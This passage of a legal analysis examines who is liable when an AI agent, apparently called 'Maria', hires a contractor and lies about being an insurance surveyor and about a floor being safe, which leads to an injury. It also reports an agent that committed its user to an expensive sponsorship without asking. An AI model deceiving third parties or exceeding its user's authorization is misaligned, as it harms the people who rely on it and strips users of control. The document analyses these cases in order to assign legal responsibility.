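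Workers can count as the people the law protects. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC said that it would apply section 5 to companies that mislead gig workers about pay, costs or conditions, whatever the companies call those workers. It had already acted against Uber and Amazon, and it later acted against Lyft:

- In 2017, Uber paid $20 million over inflated earnings claims. It had advertised a median income of more than $90,000 a year for some drivers in New York, when the FTC put the figure at $61,000.
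- In 2021, Amazon paid $61.7 million for keeping part of the tips that it had promised to its Flex delivery drivers.
- In 2024, Lyft paid $2.1 million over advertised hourly earnings that reflected what its top fifth of drivers made.

The Amazon case is closest to the contractor's complaint about pay, because people didn't receive money they had been promised for work they did. None of the three cases involved danger, but the FTC can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Sending workers into buildings with invented safety assurances seems to meet that test, since they can't inspect the floor beforehand and nobody benefits from a false assurance.

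However, all three companies had made the same promise to thousands of people, whereas an agent may tell each worker something different in a private message. The FTC would therefore need the logs to find a pattern. The FTC is more likely to investigate a software firm whose agent has misled workers on behalf of hundreds of customers than a shop that hired one photographer.

The FTC's attitude to toolmakers also makes such a case uncertain. In 2024, it accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive others, because the company's AI writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews. The FTC withdrew the resulting order in December 2025, under new leadership, and said that the original complaint had not shown a violation. A case is therefore unlikely to succeed just because a company sold an agent that could lie, but it would be stronger if the agent came with instructions to claim to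 be human.

An individual can't sue under section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to recover money for victims by holding that one of the agency's main ways of suing allows only injunctions. The FTC can still seek money in other ways, such as when a business breaks a specific rule. One such rule, from 2024, forbids falsely posing as a business or misrepresenting a connection with one. Maria's vague claim to be an insurance surveyor may not break it, but a false claim to work for a named insurer would.

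State laws on unfair practices can cover some cases that disclosure statutes miss. In *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), the law firm Cooley warns that state attorneys general may treat an undisclosed bot as an unfair or deceptive practice even where no statute requires disclosure, though it considers such claims questionable on the merits. That doubt seems reasonable for a bot that only fails to disclose what it is, but not for Maria, who gave a false profession and a false account of the owner's consent.

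The contractor's right to sue personally depends on the state. Maine's limit on private claims would exclude most workers. Massachusetts lets one business sue another for an unfair or deceptive practice and at least doubles the damages if the violation was knowing or wilful. A self-employed photographer could use that law, but would probably recover only the actual loss without proof that somebody at the retailer knew about the lie.

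### How close instruction affects employment status

Employment law could give the contractor more than any of these statutes, because an employee normally gets workers' compensation for an injury at work. The contractor's agreement with the platform doesn't by itself determine whether the contractor is legally an employee.

In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category between employees and the self-employed with a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Uber set the fares and contract terms, penalized drivers who declined too many trips, monitored their ratings, and limited their contact with passengers. Much of this control came from software. The court looked at how the work was done in practice and gave little weight to Uber's written terms, because the legislation exists to protect people who have no power to negotiate their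 terms.

An AI agent can control a person more closely than Uber's app did. It could tell the contractor to enter by the side door, stand two metres from each shelf, send a photograph every 30 seconds and retake any that were blurred. JURIST's commentator thinks that such exact instructions suggest employment. That is right if the instructions govern how someone works, but a customer can also specify the result exactly without becoming an employer. An order for "twelve photographs of the north wall, in daylight" describes a result, and a wedding photographer who receives an order that detailed is still self-employed.

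The length of the relationship matters too. Uber's drivers worked through the same app repeatedly, while the contractor took one job. English law also excludes people whose customer is a client of their own business, a description that would fit a professional photographer better than somebody who occasionally runs errands. Courts elsewhere have disagreed even about ride-hailing. JURIST reports that an Amsterdam appeal court ruled in January 2026 that similar drivers were not employees, and that France's highest court changed its position in 2025 after Uber altered its app.

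American law has several tests for whether a worker is an employee. For the federal minimum wage, courts ask whether the worker depends economically on the hirer or is in business independently. They consider the hirer's control over the work, the worker's chance of profit or loss, skill, investment, how permanent the relationship is, and how central the work is to the hirer's business. Most of these factors weigh against treating someone who runs a single errand for a retailer as an employee.

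California's "ABC" test is far more favourable to workers. It presumes employment unless the hirer proves all three of the following:

- A: the worker is free from the hirer's control in doing the work.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business.
- C: the worker is customarily engaged in an independent business of the same kind.

The retailer should be able to prove B, since photographing warehouses is not part of its usual business. It could fail A if the agent directed the contractor step by step, or C if the contractor has no photography business and only takes jobs from the marketplace. California exempts some photographers from this test, but only if they have a written contract that states their pay and a date for payment. If the agent didn't provide such a contract, the retailer could therefore be treated as an employer and be responsible for the $18,000, whether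 or not it was careless.

California's freelance law covers only genuine independent contractors, so a contractor found to be an employee would lose the extra $335 and the possible $1,000 but gain workers' compensation and wage claims. With $18,000 in medical bills, the contractor would clearly be better off as an employee. A lawyer would plead both classifications in the alternative.

For uninjured workers, the minimum wage is the main benefit of employment. The warehouse fee is well above it, but a $25 job would pay less than California's 2026 minimum of $16.90 an hour if it took more than about an hour and a half. At the federal minimum of $7.25, $25 would cover nearly three and a half hours.

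### European rules on hiring and managing by software

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI at work as high-risk. These include recruiting or selecting people, deciding the terms of work relationships, allocating tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring performance. The category expressly includes access to self-employment, so an agent that chooses a freelancer from a list of profiles could fall within it. Companies that use high-risk systems must arrange human oversight and tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them. These duties would bind the retailer, which article 50(1) does not.

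The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Employment is among the postponed fields, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends on what its provider intended it for. A firm that sells an agent as a recruiter will find it hard to avoid that classification, but one that sells a general assistant could argue that its customer chose to use it for hiring. That argument is weaker if the firm built in a connection to a hiring marketplace.

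The Platform Work Directive (2024) regulates the marketplace instead. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. They must presume that a platform employs a worker if the facts show direction and control under national law, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also gives rights to people who really are self-employed. The platform must tell them how its automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close their account.

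The directive covers platforms anywhere in the world if the work is done in the EU, but only if they organize the work, so a site that just displays advertisements is excluded. RentAHuman holds the money, offers matching and handles disputes, though it would presumably say that it only introduces the parties and that its customers give the instructions. Even if the directive applies, direction by a customer's agent may not count as direction by the platform, and the presumption doesn't make the retailer an employer. A worker who takes detailed orders from the retailer's software could therefore find that the presumption applies to the platform even though the retailer controls the work.

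A worker in a country that missed the deadline couldn't rely on this directive directly against the marketplace, because EU directives generally bind governments, not private companies. The worker would have to use the existing national tests for employment.

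## How the loss is divided among developer, deployer and user

Suppose a court finds the retailer, the deployer and the developer all liable for the contractor's fall. The contractor can collect the $18,000 only once, so the three companies have to divide it. The court decides how much each company is to blame, but the one most to blame may not be the one that pays.

### Shares of fault

Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole sum from any defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution. Under comparative fault, the court sets the shares by giving each party a percentage of the blame, including the claimant if the claimant was careless.

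Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the retailer for letting its agent answer safety questions unsupervised, 30% to the deployer for not testing the agent on site plans, and 20% to the developer for a model that gives assurances without evidence. These shares are invented, and the developer's is probably too high, since a claim against the developer is hard to win. If the contractor collects the full $18,000 from the deployer, the deployer bears its own $5,400 share and can claim $9,000 from the retailer and $3,600 from the developer.

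The table shows what changes if the retailer has no money or nobody can find it.

| Situation | Contractor receives | Retailer pays | Deployer pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $18,000 | $9,000 | $5,400 | $3,600 |
| Retailer can't pay, joint and several liability | $18,000 | $0 | $10,800 | $7,200 |
| Retailer can't pay, each company owes only its share | $9,000 | $0 | $5,400 | $3,600 |

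In the second row, the other two companies split the missing $9,000 in proportion to their own fault. A California appeal court took this approach in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983).

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the state. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant that is more than 50% responsible, so the deployer would owe $5,400 there. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. England keeps it, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a judge divide the loss in whatever way is "just and equitable".

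Where each company owes only its own share, the deployer and the developer have a strong incentive to blame a retailer that isn't in court to defend itself. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993) that a jury can assign fault to someone who is not a party to the case. If the deployer and the developer persuaded the jury that a vanished retailer was 80% to blame, the contractor would get only $3,600.

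The contractor's own carelessness reduces these sums further. A contractor who was a quarter to blame would be entitled to $13,500, or $6,750 in the last row's situation. A few states, including Maryland and North Carolina, still deny a careless claimant any damages for negligence.

Many of these cases would settle. In California, if the deployer settled for $4,000, the contractor's claim against the others would fall to $14,000. The deployer would also be safe from contribution claims if a judge found that it had settled in good faith.

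### Deciding who was at fault

*Acting with AI* argues that tort law can already divide blame for an agent's conduct, but that people tend to blame only the user or only the company that built the system. It proposes that courts read the agent's log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorized.

*Acting with AI* gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. According to the paper, the crucial question is whether a large sponsorship was part of a plan he shared with the agent or something the agent chose without consulting him.

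The same reading would help the retailer, because its log would show a request for photographs but no human approval of the insurance survey. But a log is better evidence of what happened than of what people failed to do, so it wouldn't show that the retailer never considered checking safety messages or that the deployer skipped a test. A court that relied too heavily on the log would probably assign the retailer too little blame.

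### Contracts that move the loss

The companies may have agreed in advance to divide the loss differently. The law firm Clifford Chance writes in *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) that the customer usually bears the risk of what an agent does. Suppliers typically provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that under current terms of service, the user is responsible for what an agent does without a human checkpoint. It adds that companies can't contract out of liability for fraud or gross negligence.

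The deployer's terms may also cap its liability, for instance at 12 months' fees, which is $600 if the retailer pays $50 a month. If the contractor collects all $18,000 from the retailer, the retailer would normally recover a $5,400 contribution from the deployer, but a broadly worded cap could reduce that to $600.

Indemnities can shift even more of the loss. If the retailer promised to cover any claim arising from its use of the agent, it also bears the deployer's $5,400, for a total of $14,400. If the deployer gave the developer a similar promise and passed that cost on to the retailer too, the retailer bears the full $18,000, though it is probably the company least able to pay. If the retailer is insolvent, these promises are worthless, and the other two are back in the position shown in the table.

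A recent lawsuit tests how far a developer can rely on such a promise. In July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man facing charges of sexually exploiting minors, alleging that he breached its terms by using its AI system, Grok, to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*) reports that this is believed to be the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output, while Brittain (2026, *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*) calls it one of the first.

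In *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, Masnick (2026) explains that xAI relies on the indemnity clause in its terms to make Harwood pay for lawsuits by his victims. He worries that xAI could use the same argument against users who broke its rules without breaking the law. But deliberate, forbidden use is the easiest case for a developer. The retailer, by contrast, only asked for photographs, and many American courts won't make one company pay for another's negligence unless the indemnity clearly says so.

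These terms do not normally reduce what the contractor can claim, because a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that allocations between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The same principle protects a contractor who has never seen the deployer's terms.

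In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), the English Court of Appeal distinguished between moving a loss and denying a claim. A company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The man's widow recovered damages from the company, which then claimed the money back from the hirer because the hire contract made the hirer responsible for the driver's negligence. English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, but the court enforced the clause because the widow kept her compensation and the clause decided only which company paid it.

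### The platform's promises and section 230

The contractor did agree to the platform's terms, which marketplaces usually write to protect themselves. Under OpenTrain's *Terms of Service*, for instance, the marketplace is not a party to contracts between clients and workers and may delay payouts because of a dispute or suspected fraud. ConductAtlas' *Broad Liability Disclaimer* summarizes Taskrabbit's terms as disclaiming responsibility for almost anything that happens through its platform.

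A platform still has to keep its own promises, such as the escrow service that RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* describes. If the platform held the contractor's $335 and released it to the wrong person, the contractor would have a good claim against the platform.

A deposit may not be available to pay the contractor. According to Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, which reproduces instructions for connecting an agent to the marketplace, customers with enterprise accounts skip the deposit on direct hires and pay only after confirming that the work is complete. A customer who has made a deposit can also open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator reviews the case.

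In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a separate obstacle to claims against the platform over Maria's lies. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so the contractor normally can't sue the platform for displaying Maria's post or failing to screen it, even if screening would have been cheap. It shouldn't matter that software wrote the post, because the information still came from the platform's customer.

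Three decisions of the federal appeals court for the western states show the limits of this protection:

- In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her. Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo carelessly left them up, but not her claim that it broke a promise to remove them. A promise to pay out escrow money should be enforceable for the same reason.
- In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued a networking site for models because it hadn't warned her about two men who used it to find victims. Section 230 did not bar the claim, though the court didn't decide whether the site had a duty to warn her. A platform that kept quiet about earlier injuries on Maria's jobs could face a similar claim.
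- In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), section 230 did not protect a site from liability for questions that it wrote and required its users to answer.

The *Roommates.com* decision could matter to RentAHuman because of the platform's "human" labels. If the platform's software adds the label by default, as Mehta and Deshkumar's account suggests, the label is arguably the platform's own information. The contractor would still have to show that the label caused a loss, and the label had nothing to do with the pit.

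EU law gives platforms less protection. A service that hosts other people's content can lose its immunity if it learns that the content is illegal and doesn't act promptly.

### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Someone who wins a judgment against a small retailer may collect little more than its insurance pays. The usual American business policy, commercial general liability insurance, covers outsiders' claims for bodily injury and property damage. If the policy doesn't mention AI, it may well cover the fall. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and many want to end it.

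In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them:

| Form | Harm excluded if it arises out of generative AI | Effect on the $18,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | The retailer loses its cover |
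| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation | The retailer keeps its cover |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | The deployer may lose its cover |

Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. An agent that writes messages clearly qualifies. The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that also appears in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48. American courts often require only a loose causal connection for those words, and a false message about the floor probably provides one, though the retailer could argue that the injury arose out of a pit and not out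 of AI.

The deployer may also have errors and omissions insurance. According to the law firm Fenwick, technology policies of this type could cover liability for software errors. However, they commonly exclude bodily injury, which insurers expect a general liability policy to cover. If the deployer's general policy has an AI exclusion, neither policy might cover the $18,000. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions policies and some others, which removes cover for claims over almost any use or development of AI. With that exclusion, the deployer could lose its cover for purely financial claims too.

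It isn't clear how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Insurance Journal interviewed in July 2026, expected most types of policy to include some version soon, but thought some insurers would charge a higher premium instead. Insurance News quotes another lawyer as saying that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication. For now, the contractor's lawyer has to read the retailer's policy to see whether it has such an exclusion.

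Insurance also affects how the contractor should argue the case. Policies generally don't cover harm that the policyholder caused intentionally, so proving that the retailer committed fraud may increase the award but leave no insurer to pay it. Negligence could therefore be the more valuable claim against a retailer with few assets.

### Who has the records

An actuary, Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, explains that insurers find agents hard to price partly because it is difficult to reconstruct what an agent did and why. The contractor has the same difficulty, and other people hold most of the evidence:

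- The platform stores the conversation between Maria and the contractor, along with the applications and account details.
- The retailer or the deployer may have the agent's instructions, the files it opened and the commands it sent to other software. These records could show that the agent had read the site plan before it called the floor clear.
- The developer may have the text that went into and came out of the model, but it may delete that text after a short time.
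- The payment company knows whose card the customer used.

The contractor should save the messages immediately. According to Pkg Stats, the marketplace emails workers a preview of new messages at most once every four hours, so the contractor's inbox may also contain part of what Maria wrote.

The next step is a letter asking each company to preserve its records. In American federal courts, a company that should have expected a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavorable to the company.

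Once the case begins, the contractor can demand documents from the defendants and subpoena other companies for theirs. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally stops online services from disclosing the contents of messages in a civil case without consent. As the recipient of Maria's messages, the contractor can give that consent. The law protects account details, such as the customer's name, less strictly. The agent's exchanges with the model are harder to get from the developer, so the contractor should first demand them from the retailer or the deployer.

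All this costs money. It may be worth it for $18,000 in medical bills, but hardly for an unpaid fee of $335.

### When nobody can identify the user

The account behind Maria may not lead to a real person. An agent can link its account to a human operator, but the fastest method, according to the instructions that Pkg Stats reproduces, is for the agent to register itself with only a name and an email address. An agent can create several identities and switch between them. Each has its own cryptographic key, which can show that the same key holder sent two messages but not who the key holder is.

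American courts let people sue an unknown defendant as "John Doe" and then subpoena the account details. English courts can order a business that innocently got mixed up in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer. This is called a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, after a 1974 House of Lords case, and the applicant normally has to pay the business's costs. The contractor has to act quickly, because the time limit for an injury claim is often only two or three years.

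These orders help only if the platform has useful information to disclose. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026) reports that customers can fund escrow by card or with USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar. A card payment can usually be traced to a cardholder, but a cryptocurrency wallet may be traceable only to an exchange that checked the wallet owner's identity, or may not be traceable at all.

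Most customers probably pay with ordinary money. Only 13 of the 303 posts in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample stated the price in a cryptocurrency, and JURIST's commentator found that the marketplace's payments run through cards and bank transfers. But a customer who never deposited money leaves no payment record, and unpaid workers are the most likely to need one.

If the retailer can't be found, the contractor can still sue the deployer, as long as some record shows whose agent it was. That may be impossible if an anonymous user built the agent with a free framework such as OpenClaw and ran an open-weight model on their own computer. In that case, no separate company sold or operated the agent, and the only full log is on the user's computer, so the contractor might not know whom to sue even with a copy of every lie Maria told.

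## Proposed reforms

Almost all of a contractor's claims fail when the user is anonymous and runs a free agent at home. Most proposed reforms address the easier problem of a company that is easy to find but denies that any of its people did anything wrong. Several are bills in Congress, where legislators have been reacting mainly to hacking rather than to agents hiring people. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on AI agents on the same day that OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face incident, a cyberattack.

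The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts think current American law may not cover agents that go rogue. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the policy to lead to fights over who pays. None of the federal bills described here had become law by early December 2026.

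### Attributing statements and knowledge to the user

The retailer can escape a fraud claim because only its software read the site plan and only its software wrote that the floor was clear. A short statute could close this gap by treating what an agent writes for a user as the user's own statement, and treating the user as knowing whatever the agent read for the task. No single author has proposed this whole rule, but its parts exist. UETA already attributes an agent's offers to its user, and Atkinson argues that a company has notice of the terms its bot has copied.

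The main argument for the rule is equal treatment. A human employee's lies would cost the retailer $21,035, while the same lies from software may cost a careful retailer only $335. The rule would also be easy to apply, since the log shows whether the agent opened the plan and the messages show what it wrote.

This reform would treat honest mistakes as fraud. If a retailer's agent opened the plan but misread the symbol for a pit, the law would treat the retailer as having known about the pit and lied. The retailer could face punitive damages for buying imperfect software, and its insurer might refuse to pay.

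A better version would attribute the agent's knowledge to the business using it only when awarding compensation, and leave punitive damages and criminal liability to the ordinary rules. The retailer would owe the $21,035 without a court having to find that anyone was dishonest. In England, section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act already comes close to this.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy are less cautious, but only about hacking. Their bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House over new AI regulation. Even if the bill passed, it wouldn't help the contractor, because Maria lied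 to a person and didn't hack a computer.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Negligence law asks what a careful business would have done, but few judges or jurors know what a carefully built AI agent looks like. In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford University proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements:

- Before doing anything irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties, the agent must describe the action and get a person to confirm it.
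- When someone might rely on its recommendation for an important decision, the agent must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During a long task, the agent must keep checking that it is still doing what the user wanted.
- Whoever controls the logs must keep tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

The confirmation requirement would have changed the warehouse job the most. Sending someone into another company's building affects third parties, so the agent would have had to show the retailer its plan, including the invented survey. If the retailer had said no, nobody would have been hurt. If it had approved, a human would have known about the lie, and the contractor could have brought an ordinary fraud claim. This works only if the agent describes its plan honestly, because a manager who approves "hire local photographer, $335" learns nothing about Maria.

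Yao illustrates the requirement about uncertainty with the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The contractor similarly relied on software, but as an outsider rather than as its user. If the requirement also protects outsiders, the agent would have had to tell the contractor that nobody had checked the floor.

Yao would have courts use the agent's log to determine whether a person set an overall goal, whether the agent's steps connect that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent had permission for the act, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. In the warehouse example, the fake survey was a means of getting the photographs, so it was connected to the retailer's goal even though the retailer never approved it. Yao would therefore hold the software firm or the developer liable for giving the agent so much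 freedom.

If the agent had instead abandoned the photographs and sent the contractor to copy customer lists that it planned to sell, the user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Yao compares the agent's conduct to a "frolic", the legal term for when an employee abandons the job for their own purposes.

One advantage of the standard is that an expert can check whether an agent has these features without judging whether a particular output was reasonable. Some coding agents already have similar features, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can ask for approval before running certain commands. But those checks concern technical risks, and Yao wants similar ones for legal risks, such as making factual claims about a third party.

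Yao admits that nobody has tested the standard and that people may get used to clicking "confirm". Users can also switch the agent to an autonomous mode. Yao would then assign them more of the blame, but would not treat permission to "send replies autonomously" as permission to invent defamatory facts. Even if every company met the standard, the agent could still get the floor wrong, and the contractor would then have to bear the $18,000.

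Congress could instead impose a broad duty of care and leave the details to courts. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on another duty of care in September. Either proposal could settle whether a developer owes a duty to a worker it has never heard of. But the September draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode AB 316, defendants in California might again be able to argue that the agent acted on its own.

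Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, which gives companies immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Companies might be more open about their agents' failures if claimants couldn't use the information against them. But the injured contractor would lose a claim, so immunity would be hard to justify without another source of compensation.

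### Liability without fault

Strict liability would apply even if everybody was careful. Yao cites the law professor David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that it might be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI. Supporters disagree about which company should be liable. Herbosch, for example, would generally choose developers.

A useful test, from a 1972 article by Calabresi and Hirschoff, is which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. Each company in the warehouse example could have done something different about the false answer.

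| Company | What it could do | Drawback of making it strictly liable |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Check the site plan or restrict the agent | It may have hired only one worker and have no money |
| Software firm | Stop the agent from calling a site safe without evidence | It may be small and uninsured |
| Developer | Train the model to deceive people less | It may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring |

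The software firm seems the best party to hold liable for false statements about safety. It knows that its agent sends people to sites, and it can spread the cost of a safeguard over thousands of jobs. The retailer could compare one plan with one message, but it can't test how the agent usually behaves.

Reformers in Congress have mostly focused on developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and the legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists Peter Welch and Angus King as later cosponsors. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. Contractors bringing product claims in the United States would no longer have to persuade a court that software is a product, which is currently their biggest obstacle.

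The contractor would still have to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities. In some incidents, a court could infer a defect from what happened, and breaking a safety law would count as a defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill keeps the idea of a reasonable alternative design, so it would still be useful to compare the ordinary agent with one that refuses to vouch for unchecked floors.

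Deployers would face less liability than developers. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorized modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss them if the developer is available and solvent. That rule makes sense for a shop that buys a finished product, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the software firm in the warehouse example, which is better able than the model's developer to prevent false answers about building sites. Whether that firm could seek dismissal would depend largely on whether a court treated a company that builds an agent on someone else's model as a deployer or a developer.

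Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

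That wording fits the contractor fairly well, because the developer didn't intend Maria's lies and the contractor has no contract with the developer. But a court might have to decide whether giving someone a false answer is an action "against" them, and whether the rule covers an unpaid fee as well as an injury. The bill concerns frontier models, the most advanced ones, so an agent that runs on a small or old model could fall outside it.

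*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a bill that would impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules. Penalties normally go to the government, so the bill's separate liability rule matters more to the contractor. The bill has one Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, a contractor injured before September 2028 might get nothing from it.

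Opponents worry about the cost. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Using the invented figures from the earlier discussion of the safer design, the ordinary agent's false assurances would cause $28,800 of injuries per 10,000 jobs, or $2.88 per job. Compensation for those injuries would add about 1% to the cost of a $300 job but more than 11% to the cost of a $25 job. If the agent followed the rule against unsupported assurances, injuries would cost 36 cents per job and the extra checks another 36 cents.

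A software firm that specializes in site visits could afford those amounts, although legal costs and awards for pain and suffering would increase them. A developer would find it harder because it can't tell which of its customers are hiring people. It might raise its prices for everyone or ban all hiring, even though the great majority of jobs hurt nobody.

Strict liability could also discourage businesses from using agents even when agents are safer than people. Suppose an agent causes half as many injuries as human assistants do. A business that used the agent would pay for every injury, while a business that used humans would pay only when somebody had been careless or dishonest. Limiting strict liability to injuries that result from a false statement would reduce this problem, because that rule is closer to the liability employers already have for their employees' lies.

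### Europe's withdrawn directive and the English view

The European Commission proposed a more modest reform in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made parts of a claim easier to prove. Under certain conditions, a claimant who showed that a business had breached a duty of care could have asked the court to presume that the breach caused what the AI did. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

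The presumption would have helped the contractor against a retailer that let its agent answer safety questions unsupervised. The retailer couldn't have simply replied that the agent might have given the same answer even if supervised. The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers similar help, but only against companies that make or supply the product, not against a business that merely uses it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) introduces a podcast in which Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach.

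If the old text were revived, the contractor would still have to prove that somebody was at fault, which is often the hardest part. Reviving it also would not help a fraud claim that fails because no human was dishonest.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce doesn't think English law needs a special regime for AI. It expects judges to apply the existing rules on negligence, contract and misrepresentation to new facts, as they have done with other technologies. That view is reasonable for the contractor's claim, given section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, but less convincing for the warehouse owner, who can't use that section and may lose if the retailer was careful.

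### Making agents traceable

These rights are of little use to a contractor who can't find the retailer. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt argues for more "visibility", so that outsiders and regulators can see which agents are operating and what they are doing. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2024) assess three ways to provide this: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

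An identifier for AI agents could work like a car's number plate. The agent would attach it to every job post and message, and a register would link it to the account holder, the software firm and perhaps an insurer. If the platform refused posts without a valid identifier, the contractor could find the retailer in a few minutes instead of asking a court for a subpoena. That would have made the $335 claim worth bringing, although it wouldn't have prevented the fall.

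Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, includes a registry of trusted agents run by the Federal Trade Commission. According to a summary by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), the earlier draft would require agents to make clear to websites and online services that they have valid authorization. But the proposal mostly aims to help consumers use their own agents for shopping and similar tasks on certain large platforms. The marketplace might learn that somebody had authorized Maria, but it would not have to tell the contractor who had done so.

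Legislators could add a duty to tell workers directly that software is hiring them and which customer it is acting for. The European Commission already interprets the AI Act this way for agents that make contracts, but its guidelines aren't binding. Naming the customer would do more for safety than disclosing that the hirer is software. If Maria had been required to say she was hiring for a rival of the warehouse's owner, the contractor would have been much less likely to believe that the owner had agreed to an insurance survey.

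A legislature could also adapt a rule from agency law, under which human agents who conceal their principal are personally liable on the contract. If an AI agent didn't name its user, the software firm that runs it would owe the contractor's fee. The contractor could then sue someone besides the user, as they could if the agent were human, and the firm would have a reason to make its customers identify themselves.

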